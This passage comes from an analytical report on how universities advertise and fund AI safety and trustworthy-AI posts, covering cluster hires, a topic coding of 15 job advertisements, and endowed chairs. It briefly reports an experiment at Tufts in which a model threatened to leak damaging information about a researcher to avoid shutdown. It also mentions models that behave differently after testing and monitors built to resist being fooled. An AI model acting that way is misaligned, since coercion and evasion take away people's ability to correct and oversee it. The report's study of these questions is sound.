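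Payne reported 22 hires with AI expertise across the clusters and other searches, but gave no figure for this cluster. The three new clusters he chose for 2025–26 all focused on resilience, covering coasts, community health and critical infrastructure. The previous year's new clusters had all focused on AI, so a cluster programme may not keep producing safety posts.

Nothing in the advertisements suggests an outside donor. The listings for the leader's post give its department as "AI Cluster Hire Initiative", under Academic Affairs, so the provost's office probably controls the position. The engineering post is listed under its own department, and the two units that share the post may also share its cost.

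### Trust and safety as part of a larger plan

Old Dominion puts "Trustworthy AI" in the title of every post. Stony Brook University also names it in a title, but the advertisement is open to all areas of AI and machine learning. The computer science department sought several assistant and associate professors for fall 2026 and listed trustworthy AI as one of three preferred specialities, along with generative AI for programming and AI for science.

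The Stony Brook positions are all in one department, so they form a group of hires rather than a cluster across disciplines. With approval from the State University of New York (SUNY), associate professors can also receive the title of SUNY Empire Innovation Professor, but assistant professors can't. The title suggests a link to a state programme, though the advertisement doesn't give the source of the salaries or the number of positions.

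The University of Texas at Arlington's *Multiple Open Rank Faculty Positions Artificial Intelligence Cluster Job* has no safety term in its title. The university sought professors of any rank to start on 1 September 2026 in its colleges of business, engineering and science, with the tenure home in one of the three. The cluster's theme is "strong AI", which Arlington uses to mean systems that rest on human knowledge such as scientific theories and regulations, whereas philosophers use it for machines that truly have minds. Arlington wants these systems to explain their outputs, understand risks and resist manipulation, and it hopes to become a leader in "trustworthy, responsible intelligent systems". Safety is thus part of the whole cluster's purpose, and the six sample areas include security and explainability, but Arlington would also welcome a specialist in probabilistic modelling or AI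 education. The advertisement does not give the number of positions or the source of funding.

Johns Hopkins University announced a major investment in data science and AI in August 2023, according to its *Founding Director, Data Science Institute*. It plans to add 150 tenure-track professors at all ranks to its engineering school. Thirty will be Bloomberg Distinguished Professors and 80 will belong to a new Data Science and AI Institute, which leaves 40 others. Bloomberg's gifts presumably support the 30 distinguished chairs, but the university's advertisements describe the other 120 positions only as its own investment.

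Johns Hopkins University's 2025–26 notice, *Tenure-Track Faculty*, lists seven clusters that cross departments, including "People, Policy, Governance, and Ethics of AI" and "Security and Safety of Autonomous Systems". The university doesn't say how many of the 150 positions either will get. If it divided the 80 institute positions equally among the seven clusters, which it has given no sign of doing, these two would get about 23 together, several times as many as Old Dominion's entire cluster. The safety cluster covers autonomous systems, which could mean drones and cars at least as much as language models.

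The university had planned work on ethics and society before the expansion. In October 2022, Mark Dredze (2022, *Johns Hopkins*) advertised senior endowed chairs for a cluster on "AI and Society", to be matched by an equal number of junior hires. The cluster was open to people working on the ethics, fairness and accountability of AI. Baltimore Fishbowl reported that the university had hired nearly half of the 80 institute professors by the time Dredze became the institute's first director.

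Johns Hopkins has since faced federal research cuts. In 2025 it froze staff hiring and planned to slow construction by as much as 20%, The Baltimore Banner reported. AI faculty recruitment seems to have continued. The computer science department reported 22 tenure-track AI hires in the previous year and was still recruiting in 2025–26. It may have helped that Johns Hopkins, unlike a state university, could still post an operating surplus, which Higher Ed Dive put at $491.6 million for fiscal 2025.

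### Large AI clusters with little room for safety

The University at Albany, part of the SUNY system, planned to hire 27 professors after New York State allocated $75 million to the university's AI Plus initiative. UAlbany's *AI Faculty Cluster Hire* attributes the hiring itself to $5.2 million from a $53 million SUNY programme. That comes to about $193,000 per position. The university doesn't specify whether this is a yearly sum, which would cover a salary, or a single payment, which would cover little more than a start-up package.

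Albany's 27 positions cover fields including public health, education, homeland security and political science. None is designated for AI safety. The university's stated reasons for hiring include drug discovery and extreme weather, and the subjects it plans to teach include ethics. It had filled 18 of the positions by December 2024.

Boston University began a three-year AI cluster hire in 2023, led by its Faculty of Computing & Data Sciences with Computer Science and Mathematics & Statistics. The university's *CDS Launches AI Cluster Hiring Initiative* divides the field into foundations, methods and use-inspired work. It lists "Artificial General Intelligence" among the methods and explainable AI among the uses, but does not list safety. The university's *Associate and Assistant Professors, Artificial Intelligence, Faculty of Computing & Data Sciences* mentions "several" positions but gives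 no number or source of funds.

WashU plans more than 30 hires over three years. The provost's office leads the programme with the deans of six schools, and the university describes it as its own investment. One of the four themes, agentic AI (systems that act with some independence), is close to safety. The university wants people who model interactions among many such systems, and people who study the laws and institutions needed to oversee them. A researcher on multi-agent risk or AI regulation could apply under this theme. The other themes are human values and creative practice, imaging, and models of the physical world. The number of positions for the agentic theme will depend partly on which departments submit proposals this month.

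At the University of Utah, the word "responsible" describes the programme more than the posts. The initiative plans three or four clusters over three hiring cycles, starting in the 2026 academic year. It first advertised two positions for researchers who use AI to model and monitor the environment. The university described them as a bold effort to build a cluster on environmental challenges. It has since advertised two more positions, one in workforce development and AI literacy and one in the use of AI for teaching and learning. A planned health cluster is on hold until access to patient data improves.

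Utah says it values transparency and the ethical use of AI, and one of the environmental posts covers AI's ecological footprint. But a specialist in flood forecasting would be a natural choice, unlike a specialist in deceptive language models. Counting all four positions as "responsible AI" because of the initiative's name would exaggerate the demand for safety research. The Rochester Institute of Technology avoids that ambiguity by calling its programme an AI cluster. RIT's *Cluster Hires* includes a post in 3D digital design.

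### The sequence since 2022

The University of Oklahoma ran the earliest of these searches with a safety-related title. Its *Three Faculty Positions in Data Science* (2022) advertised a cluster hire, with applications under review from 1 October 2022. One position was for an assistant professor in "Trustable AI", by which the university meant AI that is explainable, guided by humans and based on science. That position was based in electrical and computer engineering, with possible joint appointments in computer science, psychology and industrial engineering. The other two were in AI hardware and software architectures and in teamwork between people and computers.

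Oklahoma's post and the AI and Society cluster at Johns Hopkins both came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so neither can have been a response to it. Emory University (2023) also hired 19 people in 2022 through its AI.Humanity initiative, and more in 2023. At least one of them has interests that include fairness and AI governance, alongside health data.

| First notice | University | Lines | Who pays | Home departments | Where safety or trust appears |
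|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Oklahoma | 3 | Not stated | Mainly Electrical and Computer Engineering | Title of one post |
| October 2022; expanded August 2023 | Johns Hopkins | 150 | University; Bloomberg gifts for some chairs | Engineering school, with other schools for the Bloomberg chairs | Two of seven clusters |
| 2023 | Boston University | "Several" | Not stated | Computing & Data Sciences and partner departments | Explainable AI in a list |
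| By December 2024 | Albany | 27 | New York State and SUNY | Many, from philosophy to epidemiology | Ethics in teaching plans |
| November 2024 | Old Dominion | At least 4 | Apparently the provost's office | Four departments | Title of every post |
| Academic year 2026 | Utah | 4 so far | Initiative, vice president's office and department | Chosen from several colleges | Name of the programme |
| For fall 2026 | Stony Brook | "Multiple" | Not stated | Computer Science | Title, then one of three preferences |
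| For September 2026 | UT Arlington | "Multiple" | Not stated | Colleges of Business, Engineering and Science | Description of the theme |
| Autumn 2026 | WashU | More than 30 | University | Six schools | Part of one of four themes |

The larger cluster hires have weaker designations. Albany and WashU together account for at least 57 positions, none of them reserved for safety. Oklahoma and Old Dominion have together advertised about five positions that specify trust in both the title and the text.

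A university can also designate a position without building a cluster. In October 2024, the School of Information at the University of Texas at Austin sought up to two professors in "Building Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI Systems" (Lease, 2024, *Tenure-Track Hiring in Human-Centered & Responsible AI @ UT Austin*). Both positions were in one school, so no other unit had to agree on the theme.

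Two British universities have gone further towards AI safety with individual posts, and universities in Canada, continental Europe and Asia may well have done the same. The University of Cambridge's *University Assistant Professor in Responsible Machine Learning* is a joint post between the engineering department and the Institute for Technology and Humanity. Its possible research areas include AI safety, algorithmic fairness and interpretability.

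The University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety*, which York had advertised by mid-2025, has the most direct title of all. A British lecturer is roughly equivalent to an assistant professor, and the salary was £45,413 to £55,755. The computer science department wanted someone for its group in high-integrity systems engineering, which has long assessed the safety of complex computer-based systems, so work on alignment might fit the post less well than the title suggests. The lectureship is "proleptic", meaning that the person starts as a research fellow, here with the university's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, and later becomes a lecturer.

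## Which research topics the advertisements ask for

The University of York advertised again for a Lecturer in AI Safety on 30 June 2026, without the three initial years as a research fellow described in its 2025 notice. The new notice asks for a doctorate in AI, safety analysis or a combination of the two (or equivalent experience), along with knowledge of both fields, but doesn't mention alignment. Safety analysis is the engineering practice of working out how a system could cause harm and how to prevent it. The research group has done such work for nearly four decades and has long-standing links with companies such as Rolls-Royce and Jaguar Land Rover.

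The University of York's *Lecturer in AI* (2026) leaves the word "safety" out of its title, but another copy of the notice includes it. Both copies have the same reference number, salary and closing date, and open with the same description of the department. A count based on titles could therefore record this job as a safety post or an ordinary AI post, depending on which copy the researcher found. The text below the title is a better guide to what a department wants.

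### Fifteen advertisements

The sample used here contains 15 advertisements from 2024 to 2026. Nine of them put safety, trust or security in the title of the post. Three of the nine concern safety: York's two lectureships, from 2025 and 2026, and the University of Warwick's *Assistant Professor* (2025) post in "Safe Large Language Models". Five use the word "trustworthy":

- Binghamton University's *EIP Professor for Trustworthy AI* (2025)
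- Old Dominion University's *Associate/Full Professor of Trustworthy AI in Cybersecurity (Tenure Track/Tenured)*, the post for a cluster leader
- Stony Brook University's *Assistant/Associate Professor (EIP Trustworthy AI in the era of Large Language models)*
- the University of Luxembourg's *Full Professor Or Associate Professor (Promotion Track) in Trustworthy and Sovereign AI*
- a post in "Trustworthy and Scalable AI Systems" at the University of Colorado Boulder, whose notice seems to date from late 2024

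The ninth is UC San Diego's *Assistant, Associate, or Full Professor (Ladder Rank)* (2025), for AI systems and security.

The other six advertisements mention safety, trust or a related topic only in the text. They are UC Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML* (2026), the University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence*, Bowdoin College's *Assistant Professor of Computer Science*, Binghamton University's post in AI and society, and the cluster notices from the University of Texas at Arlington and Johns Hopkins University.

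The 15 advertisements are a convenience sample, found by searching for the labels. They can show what departments mean by "trustworthy" or "safety", but not how often departments use the words. Eleven are American, three are British and one is from Luxembourg. The sample includes no open searches and no advertisements from philosophy departments, law schools or public policy schools. It also omits some designated posts, including Cambridge's in responsible machine learning and UT Austin's in responsible AI systems.

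The University of Georgia's post in AI security, the earlier example of a title that limits a department's choices, is also too old for the sample. The department's page has no date, but the university's *Hiring* notice for what seems to be the same post gives a starting date of August 2020.

### The coding rule, applied to one advertisement

Eight topics cover most of what a safety researcher might look for in an advertisement:

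- *AI security and adversarial robustness*: protecting AI systems from attack, or using AI in cybersecurity
- *Privacy*: keeping personal data from leaking when people train or use a model
- *Fairness and explainability*: finding discrimination in automated decisions, and giving people reasons for those decisions
- *Interpretability and control*: understanding a model's inner workings, and steering what it does
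- *Evaluation and benchmarking*: testing what a system can do and how it behaves
- *Alignment*: making a system pursue what its designers or users intend
- *Misinformation and online harm*: false content, harassment and manipulation on internet platforms
- *Policy and governance*: the laws, standards and institutions that apply to AI

An advertisement gets one mark for each topic that its description of the research names, even briefly or by an obvious synonym. The words "safety", "trustworthy", "responsible" and "ethical" don't count by themselves, because the aim is to find out what they refer to. General descriptions of the university and requirements for background knowledge don't count either. York, for example, wants its lecturer to be aware of recent work in areas such as explainability, but this isn't a request for research on explainability.

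UC Irvine's advertisement, for example, scores four out of eight. The department of electrical engineering and computer science wants expertise in one or more "fundamentals of AI" and gives five groups of examples. The first two, on new kinds of models and on efficient techniques, earn no marks. The third, "the interpretability and controllability of AI systems", earns one mark for interpretability and control. The fourth, "security, privacy and safety for AI", earns one for security and one for privacy, but none for safety. The fifth, on methods for evaluation and benchmarking, earns the last mark. The advertisement also lists application domains, including drones, power grids and materials science, but none of these match a topic.

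Under this rule, controllability is counted once, with interpretability, where the department listed it. Some researchers would count it as part of alignment.

| Advertisement | Label in | Security | Privacy | Fairness, explainability | Interpretability, control | Evaluation | Alignment | Online harm | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of York, 2025 | Title | ✓ | | | | | | | |
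| University of York, 2026 | Title | | | | | | | | |
| University of Warwick | Title | | | | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Binghamton University, Trustworthy AI | Title | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | |
| Old Dominion University | Title | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | | |
| Stony Brook University | Title | | | | | | | | |
| University of Luxembourg | Title | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| University of Colorado Boulder | Title | | | ✓ | | | | | |
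| UC San Diego | Title | ✓ | | | | | | | |
| UC Irvine | Text | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| University of Arizona | Text | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | | |
| Bowdoin College | Text | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| Binghamton University, AI and Society | Text | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | ✓ | |
| University of Texas at Arlington | Text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | ✓ |
| Johns Hopkins University | Text | ✓ | | | | | | | ✓ |
| Total, label in title (9) | | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
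| Total, label in text (6) | | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total (15) | | 10 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Several of these marks are debatable. Arizona gets one for security because it wants people who work on "AI-driven cybersecurity", which uses AI as a tool and needn't involve protecting it. Johns Hopkins gets one for the security of autonomous systems. Arlington gets one for policy because it mentions the legal implications of AI, but none for interpretability because it mentions interpretable models only as one technique for explaining decisions. Luxembourg's "adversarial testing, verification, and certification" counts as evaluation. Reversing all of these decisions would still leave security and fairness ahead of every other topic and alignment near the bottom.

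### What "trustworthy" and "safety" stand for

Security, privacy, and fairness and explainability account for 23 of the 33 marks. Twelve of the 15 advertisements name at least one of them.

The advertisements use "trustworthy" for quite different jobs. Bowdoin, an undergraduate college in Maine, lists explainability, interpretability and privacy as example topics. Old Dominion prioritizes the security, privacy and safety implications of AI systems. Luxembourg accepts achievements in any of six areas, including robustness, software engineering and the "safe and sovereign deployment" of AI on cloud and other infrastructure. Stony Brook does not define the term.

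Binghamton University's senior post in trustworthy AI is the broadest. The university wanted a tenured full professor with a record in one or more of 11 areas. "AI safety and fairness" comes first, but later entries include AI in energy systems and AI in manufacturing and supply chains, which are uses of AI rather than work on making it safe. An engineer who had spent her career forecasting the load on power grids could claim to fit the description, even if she didn't consider her work trustworthy AI.

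The University of Colorado Boulder requires interests in AI and in either computer systems or programming languages. Its computer science department notes that people use techniques from automated reasoning, in which computers construct or check proofs, to reason about the safety and fairness of AI systems. It also mentions using machine learning to speed up the search for proofs. This is respectable safety research, but the eight topics barely cover it, and they miss York's safety engineering almost completely. York's 2026 notice scores zero even though it is plainly about safety.

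Advertisements with the label in the title get a median of one mark, compared with three for the others. This is partly because advertisements without the label in the title had to name relevant topics to enter the sample. But those with the label also often give little detail. UC San Diego asks for AI systems and security, "broadly understood", at the level of persons, devices and systems, and for all aspects of data science. This description is broad enough to cover both hospital devices and cloud computing, which the advertisement mentions as applications.

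The count for policy is low partly because some universities advertise policy posts separately. San Diego did so in its *Assistant, Associate, or Full Professor of Artificial Intelligence & Public Policy (JPF04399)*. (The short notice for that search describes the post as one in AI systems and security, while the security advertisement accepts doctorates in political science and economics, so the two texts seem to have been copied from each other.) Johns Hopkins has a separate track for AI policy. The low count in advertisements for technical researchers therefore doesn't mean that universities have little interest in policy.

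### New demand, or a new name for old demand

This pattern may mean that departments now want research on AI safety, which few of them asked for before. Or they may want much the same security, fairness and explainability research as before, and have started to call it safety or trustworthy AI.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether someone with a conventional research record would already meet the advertisement. For example, one applicant might be a security researcher who has published attacks that make image classifiers mislabel photographs and has used machine learning to detect intruders on computer networks. Another might be a fairness researcher who has measured racial bias in lending models and built tools that explain to customers why a bank turned them down. Neither has worked on alignment or the safety of language models. The test compares only their research topics with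 the text of the advertisement, and leaves out their rank and degrees.

The security researcher fits 10 of the 15 advertisements: UC Irvine, UC San Diego, Arizona, both Binghamton positions, Old Dominion, Stony Brook, Arlington, Johns Hopkins and Luxembourg. The fairness researcher fits at least eight, including Bowdoin, and 11 advertisements fit at least one of the two researchers.

Of the other four, York's two lectureships require knowledge of safety analysis, and Boulder's post requires work in systems or programming languages. Those are established fields too. Only the University of Warwick asks for experience that would have been hard to find before large language models existed, such as fine-tuning them for "safety alignment" and connecting them to outside documents to use in their answers.

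This test is easy to pass when an advertisement is open to nearly everyone in AI. Stony Brook considers all areas of AI and machine learning, and Johns Hopkins has a general track for data science and AI, so fitting either advertisement is weak evidence about the safety label. The reverse test is also useful, with the invented alignment researcher from earlier, who studies whether future systems will accept correction from their operators.

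The alignment researcher could make a case for himself at six institutions. Irvine's advertisement mentions controllability. Binghamton's mentions AI safety for its senior post, which he could seek if he has the record for a full professorship. Warwick wants alignment work applied to transport. Stony Brook, Johns Hopkins and Bowdoin would consider him because they are open to AI researchers generally, so the label makes no difference to his chances there. The security researcher, who has no interest in alignment, has more options under these labels than he does.

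The University of Georgia's *Assistant/Associate Professor Position in Cybersecurity* (2025), which does not use the labels, is open to all aspects of cybersecurity, including approaches based on AI, and requires a strong record in cybersecurity venues. The security researcher could apply there and to Old Dominion with much the same papers. But a specialist in hardware security who had never worked on AI could apply only to Georgia, because Old Dominion requires a strong research record in trustworthy AI. The label therefore changes who can get the job by shifting the position from other areas of security towards AI, though not towards alignment.

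Two University of Texas at Arlington notices for posts starting in autumn 2026 describe AI security work differently. *Open Faculty Positions in the Computer Science and Engineering Department* lists cybersecurity as a field of interest, particularly the security problems that generative AI creates, but does not call this safety or trustworthy AI. The university's cluster notice is for people who can protect AI from adversarial attacks and data breaches, and it describes their work as a contribution to trustworthy AI. A researcher who defends language models against attack could apply to either.

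Binghamton's post in AI and society looks like the clearest case of relabelling, because the job would be the same without the words "AI Safety & Trustworthiness". The area with that name covers hostile attacks, bots and the integrity of platforms. Three of the other four areas are online harm, misinformation and machine learning for social media, with interests that include radicalisation, coordinated information operations and content moderation.

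The dates suggest that not every department simply put a fashionable label on an old job. Georgia was recruiting in AI security in early 2020, before designated positions became common. By 2025 it was asking for cybersecurity in general, with AI as one approach among several. Relabeling should have moved its wording the other way, from general cybersecurity toward AI.

The second reading therefore explains most of this sample, although security research on AI has itself changed. An entry such as Binghamton's "securing generative AI models" would have made little sense in 2018. Departments have asked established fields to work on new systems, which goes beyond renaming those fields but doesn't amount to a decision to hire in alignment. A firmer answer would require comparing advertisements from the same departments before and after 2022, and this sample has only one such pair, from Georgia.

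### Deception, oversight and alignment

None of the 15 advertisements mentions deceptive behaviour by models, power-seeking, loss of control or the oversight of highly capable systems. Much safety research concerns problems like these, which become more serious as systems become more capable. For instance, a model might behave well in tests and differently afterwards, or do work that its human supervisors can no longer check.

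Arlington comes closest to listing oversight as a research topic. One of its six sample areas is human-in-the-loop machine learning, in which people guide a system's training and correct its decisions. The cluster's general description also calls for systems that "ensure responsible actions that meet societal expectations", which is close to a definition of alignment. But the advertisement uses "align" only for research areas and disciplines that suit the university's interests, not for AI.

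The University of York's 2025 lectureship was more open to current work than its 2026 successor. Applicants had to present their vision for one of three priorities: the safety of large language models, the integrated safety and security of AI, or the safety of embodied AI, such as robots. Someone who studied deception in language models could have written a proposal under the first, but would still have needed publications that combined AI with safety analysis, which few alignment researchers have. The 2026 notice dropped the three priorities.

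Warwick's advertisement is therefore the only one marked for alignment. The new assistant professor would join the university's Safe Autonomy Research Group and make language models safe enough for use in transport on land, at sea and in the air. The notice lists new alignment methods among several challenges, along with designs for agentic systems. It also mentions projects funded by Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, and the hope of influencing international safety standards.

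Warwick's post is also the only one of the 15 that is not permanent and cannot become permanent. It is a fixed-term research job with little teaching, and the university accepted applications for only two weeks in September 2025. None of the other 14 advertisements mentions alignment.

Universities do use this vocabulary for junior and temporary research jobs. King's College London's *Postdoctoral Research Associate/Fellow (Technical AI Safety)* (2025) describes a project to monitor a language model's internal activity for signs of "deception, harmfulness, jailbreaking, and power-seeking behaviours". The researchers want monitors with mathematical guarantees that hold even when someone tries to fool them. A grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy funds the post, which ends on 31 October 2027.

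UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks for formal frameworks for "safe and aligned AI systems" and research on planning, reinforcement learning and decision-making with incomplete information. The job lasts one year and may be extended. The University of Oxford's *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* (2026), also a one-year job, asks for someone to evaluate systems whose behaviour keeps changing during the evaluation because they are still learning. Oxford's research assistantship on AI safety, mentioned earlier, is also fixed-term.

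These notices can be specific because each describes a project or programme that already exists. The researchers who applied for funding at King's had to say what they would study, and the postdoc will help them study it. A professor chooses her own problems, perhaps for 30 years, so a department has less reason to specify them. A reader who looked only at temporary posts would therefore see much more academic demand for alignment research than the faculty advertisements show.

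### The case for broad wording

Committees have good reasons to describe research topics broadly. They want a large pool of applicants, and each specific topic they list may put off a strong candidate who works on a related one. If they make a topic a formal requirement, they may also have to reject applicants who don't meet it, as they would under Miami University's rules. Nine of the 15 advertisements have explicitly open wording. For example, Binghamton states in both of its advertisements that the listed areas are not the only ones, and Arlington calls its six areas a "non-exhaustive sample".

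Departments also have a financial reason to choose their wording carefully. San Diego expects its new professor to build a federally funded research programme. Binghamton's advertisement for a senior post lists the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and the National Institutes of Health among the agencies to approach. A department that needs its professors to win such grants will probably describe research in terms that those agencies recognise, and "security" or "healthcare" is a safer choice than a term that many reviewers associate with one community.

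If an advertisement omits alignment, that is therefore weak evidence that the department would reject an alignment researcher. The wording of Stony Brook's advertisement would allow its committee to interview one. Someone on a committee may also be interested in alignment even if the advertisement doesn't mention it. A professor who cares about deceptive models might well settle for "trustworthy AI" because her colleagues will agree to it.

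This defence is weakened by how specific the advertisements are about other topics. Irvine's mentions heat transfer as an example of a science that AI might accelerate. Arlington's lists hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that long predates the current interest in AI safety, and Binghamton's senior post lists causal effects. Someone chose to include these topics, and alignment would have taken no more space. The most likely explanation is that professors list what they and their colleagues already work on, and few of them work on alignment.

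The omission also creates a practical problem for applicants, who must still address the rest of the advertisement. Irvine wants contributions to application domains such as robotics, manufacturing or energy in addition to fundamentals. An interpretability researcher who has worked only on language models would match the first half of the advertisement unusually well, but she would have to explain before the review date of 1 December 2026 how she could contribute to applications such as self-driving cars or power grids.

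## Endowed chairs, foundation grants and government research chairs

A department that won't fund a faculty position in AI safety itself may still accept one that someone else pays for. Donors, foundations and governments have put a good deal of money into academic AI through endowed chairs, research grants, and fixed-term chairs and fellowships. But few of the endowed chairs concern safety, and the funders who care about safety mostly support people who already have jobs.

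### What an endowment yields

Universities invest the gifts behind endowed chairs in stocks, bonds and other financial products and spend some of the proceeds each year, according to the Association of American Universities. NACUBO, an association of American university business officers, surveyed 657 institutions about the financial year that ended in June 2025. On average, they spent 4.9% of their endowments, compared with the 4.7% average rate set by their spending policies. About 11% of what they paid out under those policies, or roughly $3 billion, went to endowed faculty positions.

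At 4.9%, $1 million yields $49,000 a year. The $13.7 million gift that Georgetown University announced in 2025 yields about $671,000. At the policy rate of 4.7%, the figures would be $47,000 and $644,000.

If a professor costs $200,000 a year in salary and benefits (a round number for illustration), an endowment of about $4.1 million would cover that indefinitely. A $1 million endowment mostly provides a title and a research allowance. The university would have to find another $151,000 every year, so it would probably create the post only if it wanted the professor anyway.

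Universities have created professorships with gifts as small as $1 million. The University of La Verne (2022) received that amount from the Fletcher Jones Foundation for an endowed professorship in AI, which it hoped would help expand its AI and cybersecurity courses. Tulane University received slightly over $2 million for a chair in AI (*$2 Million Gift to Establish Faculty Chair in AI*). The Tulane gift yields about $98,000 a year, or half the cost of our hypothetical professor.

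The payout also follows the markets, though slowly. 70% of the institutions in Cambridge Associates' *College and University Investment Pool Returns* spend a percentage of the endowment's average value, usually taken over several years. Suppose a $1 million fund loses a fifth of its value after two flat years. The three-year average is then $933,000, and 4.9% of that is $45,700. If the fund doesn't recover, the payout falls to $39,200 two years later. The professor's salary doesn't fall with it, so the university has to make up the difference.

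Inflation can reduce what an endowed chair pays for over the long run. The institutions in the NACUBO survey earned an average of 6.6% a year over 25 years. A 4.9% payout leaves 1.7 percentage points of that return to offset inflation, which averaged about 2.5% in the United States over the same period. The endowment for a chair created in 2000 would therefore probably pay for somewhat less today.

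### Many chairs in AI, hardly any in AI safety

Georgetown's $13.7 million came from Robert Bertrand, a retired chief executive, and Allison Bertrand. It could pay for a professor outright and leave perhaps $470,000 a year for students, postdocs and equipment. Barone (2025), in *$13.7M gift establishes endowed Computer Science chair focused on artificial intelligence*, describes the chair's purpose as research and teaching related to AI. Ethics comes up only in people's hopes for the chair. Georgetown's interim president said it would help inform AI's "ethical evolution and utilization". Lisa Singh, the computer science department's head, told The Hoya that generative AI had exposed some harms, and that she hoped for someone who thinks across disciplines and builds tools that improve people's lives. That description could fit a safety researcher or someone who uses language models to schedule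 hospital appointments. Georgetown was recruiting in September 2025 and hoped the new professor would start in fall 2026.

The University of Toronto's Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence is larger. Google gave C$10 million (*We’re celebrating Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel-winning legacy with the University of Toronto*), and the university matched it. If Toronto invested the whole C$20 million and spent from it each year at the average rate for American endowments, the chair would have C$980,000 a year. The real figure may be lower, because *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence* mentions research funds in addition to the endowed support for the professor.

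The University of Toronto's new AI chair is named after Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI, according to CP24's *University of Toronto to create AI role* (2025). The chair is not designated for safety, but the committee could choose a safety researcher because it is open to anyone in AI with a strong enough record. The university wants a leading researcher to do fundamental, curiosity-driven work, and it also hopes for startups and for applications in medicine and engineering. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, spoke of "responsible research", but the university's announcement does not mention safety.

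Georgetown and Toronto plan to recruit for their positions, while Oxford and the University of Washington gave their new chairs to professors they already employed. A gift from Michael and Hilary Ashall, which Oxford matched from an endowment fund, permanently funds a professorship in the foundations of AI. The University of Oxford's *Oxford establishes Ashall Professorship in Artificial Intelligence following Ashall donation* names Michael Wooldridge, from the university's computer science department, as the first holder.

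The University of Washington used part of a $10 million gift from Charles and Lisa Simonyi to create a chair in "Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies". It appointed Noah Smith, who already held its Amazon professorship in machine learning, and also made him vice provost for AI. The gift also has to fund scholarships, computing equipment and an AI governance committee, so the chair's share of the payout must be less than $490,000 a year. The Simonyis expressed interest in advancing AI and the university's president expressed interest in developing it responsibly, but the chair's title doesn't refer to safety or ethics. The gift may lead to an additional professor if the university gives the Amazon professorship to a new recruit.

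An anonymous couple's gift to Tufts University is more closely related to AI safety. The couple want Tufts to attract people committed to "intelligent and responsible computing". In the university's *A gift to the Tufts Institute for Artificial Intelligence funds university-wide discovery*, the engineering dean says the institute must work out how to build ethics and transparency into AI. Matthias Scheutz, who directs one of its centres, describes an experiment in which a model threatened to release damaging information about a researcher to avoid being shut down. His colleagues are exploring ways to combine generative models with components that offer provable guarantees.

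Tufts plans to use the gift to attract other donors, who would pay for the five professors it would like to hire across four schools, including a school of nutrition. The gift itself won't pay for these positions. Tufts doesn't state the amount of the gift.

Some smaller gifts are for a more specific theme than AI in general. Michigan State University's *Broad College gifted $1M for endowed professorship in responsible artificial intelligence* reports a $1 million gift for a business school professorship focused on responsible AI. Harvey Mudd College's *Harvey Mudd Establishes New Endowed Professorship* connects its new post to human-centred AI and to teaching undergraduates to evaluate systems rigorously. Binghamton University has advertised for a senior professor of trustworthy AI, but it announced a different kind of AI post in May 2026. According to its *New endowed professorship at Watson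 College to focus on artificial intelligence* (2026), the donors want someone from any discipline who uses AI in innovative ways, which has little to do with trustworthiness.

Only one of these chairs has "alignment" in its title. Vector Institute's *Gillian K. Hadfield* lists her as Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance at Johns Hopkins University. Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, divides the appointment between the School of Government and Policy and the computer science department. Michael Bloomberg's gifts support distinguished professors in many fields, so the university and Hadfield probably chose the word "alignment", not the donor. If she left, Johns Hopkins could presumably use the same money for a professor in another field.

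| Chair or gift | Amount | Yearly payout at 4.9% | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand chair, Georgetown | $13.7 million | About $671,000 | AI; ethics only in officials' remarks |
| Hinton Chair, Toronto | C$20 million with the match | Up to C$980,000 | AI |
| Ashall Professorship, Oxford | Not stated | | Foundations of AI |
| Simonyi chair, Washington | Part of $10 million | Under $490,000 | AI and emerging technologies |
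| Tufts institute | Not stated | | Responsible computing |
| Wheeler Chair, Tulane | Over $2 million | About $98,000 | AI |
| Fletcher Jones professorship, La Verne | $1 million | $49,000 | AI |
| Omura-Saxena professorship, Michigan State | $1 million | $49,000 | Responsible AI |
| Harvey Mudd professorship | Not stated | | Human-centred AI |
| Chandra professorship, Binghamton | Not stated | | Uses of AI in any discipline |
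| Hadfield's chair, Johns Hopkins | Not stated | | AI alignment and governance |

These eleven gifts are only a sample, and other chairs in safety or alignment may well exist. They seem to be rare, however, even though donors have been eager to endow chairs in AI. One reason may be that an endowment lasts much longer than a research trend. A university that accepted a chair in expert systems in 1985, for example, would have had to work around that title for decades. "Artificial intelligence" is a safer title for a permanent fund than "alignment of large language models". But durability can't explain everything, because "AI safety" is hardly narrower than "foundations of AI". Most of these donors are alumni or technology executives who gave money because they want their university to be good at AI.

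### Foundation grants go to people, not lines

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has allocated more than $4 billion since 2014 to areas that include global health, biosecurity and AI safety. In 2021 it recommended a grant of $1.5 million over three years to Stanford University for research on AI safety and alignment led by Percy Liang, who was already a professor there. Liang had earlier received $1,337,600 over four years for his own work and that of three graduate students, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*.

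A grant like this pays for research in an existing group. The foundation hoped to speed up technical work and build a pipeline of younger researchers. Stanford did not have to create a professorship, advertise one or promise anything beyond the third year, and Liang's job did not depend on a renewal.

The $1.5 million grant provided $500,000 a year. An endowment would need $10.2 million to pay out as much. If Stanford had put the $1.5 million into an endowment, it would have received $73,500 a year indefinitely. A funder who expects the next few years of AI to matter most has good reason to prefer a grant, while one who expects AI safety to remain a problem for decades might prefer an endowment.

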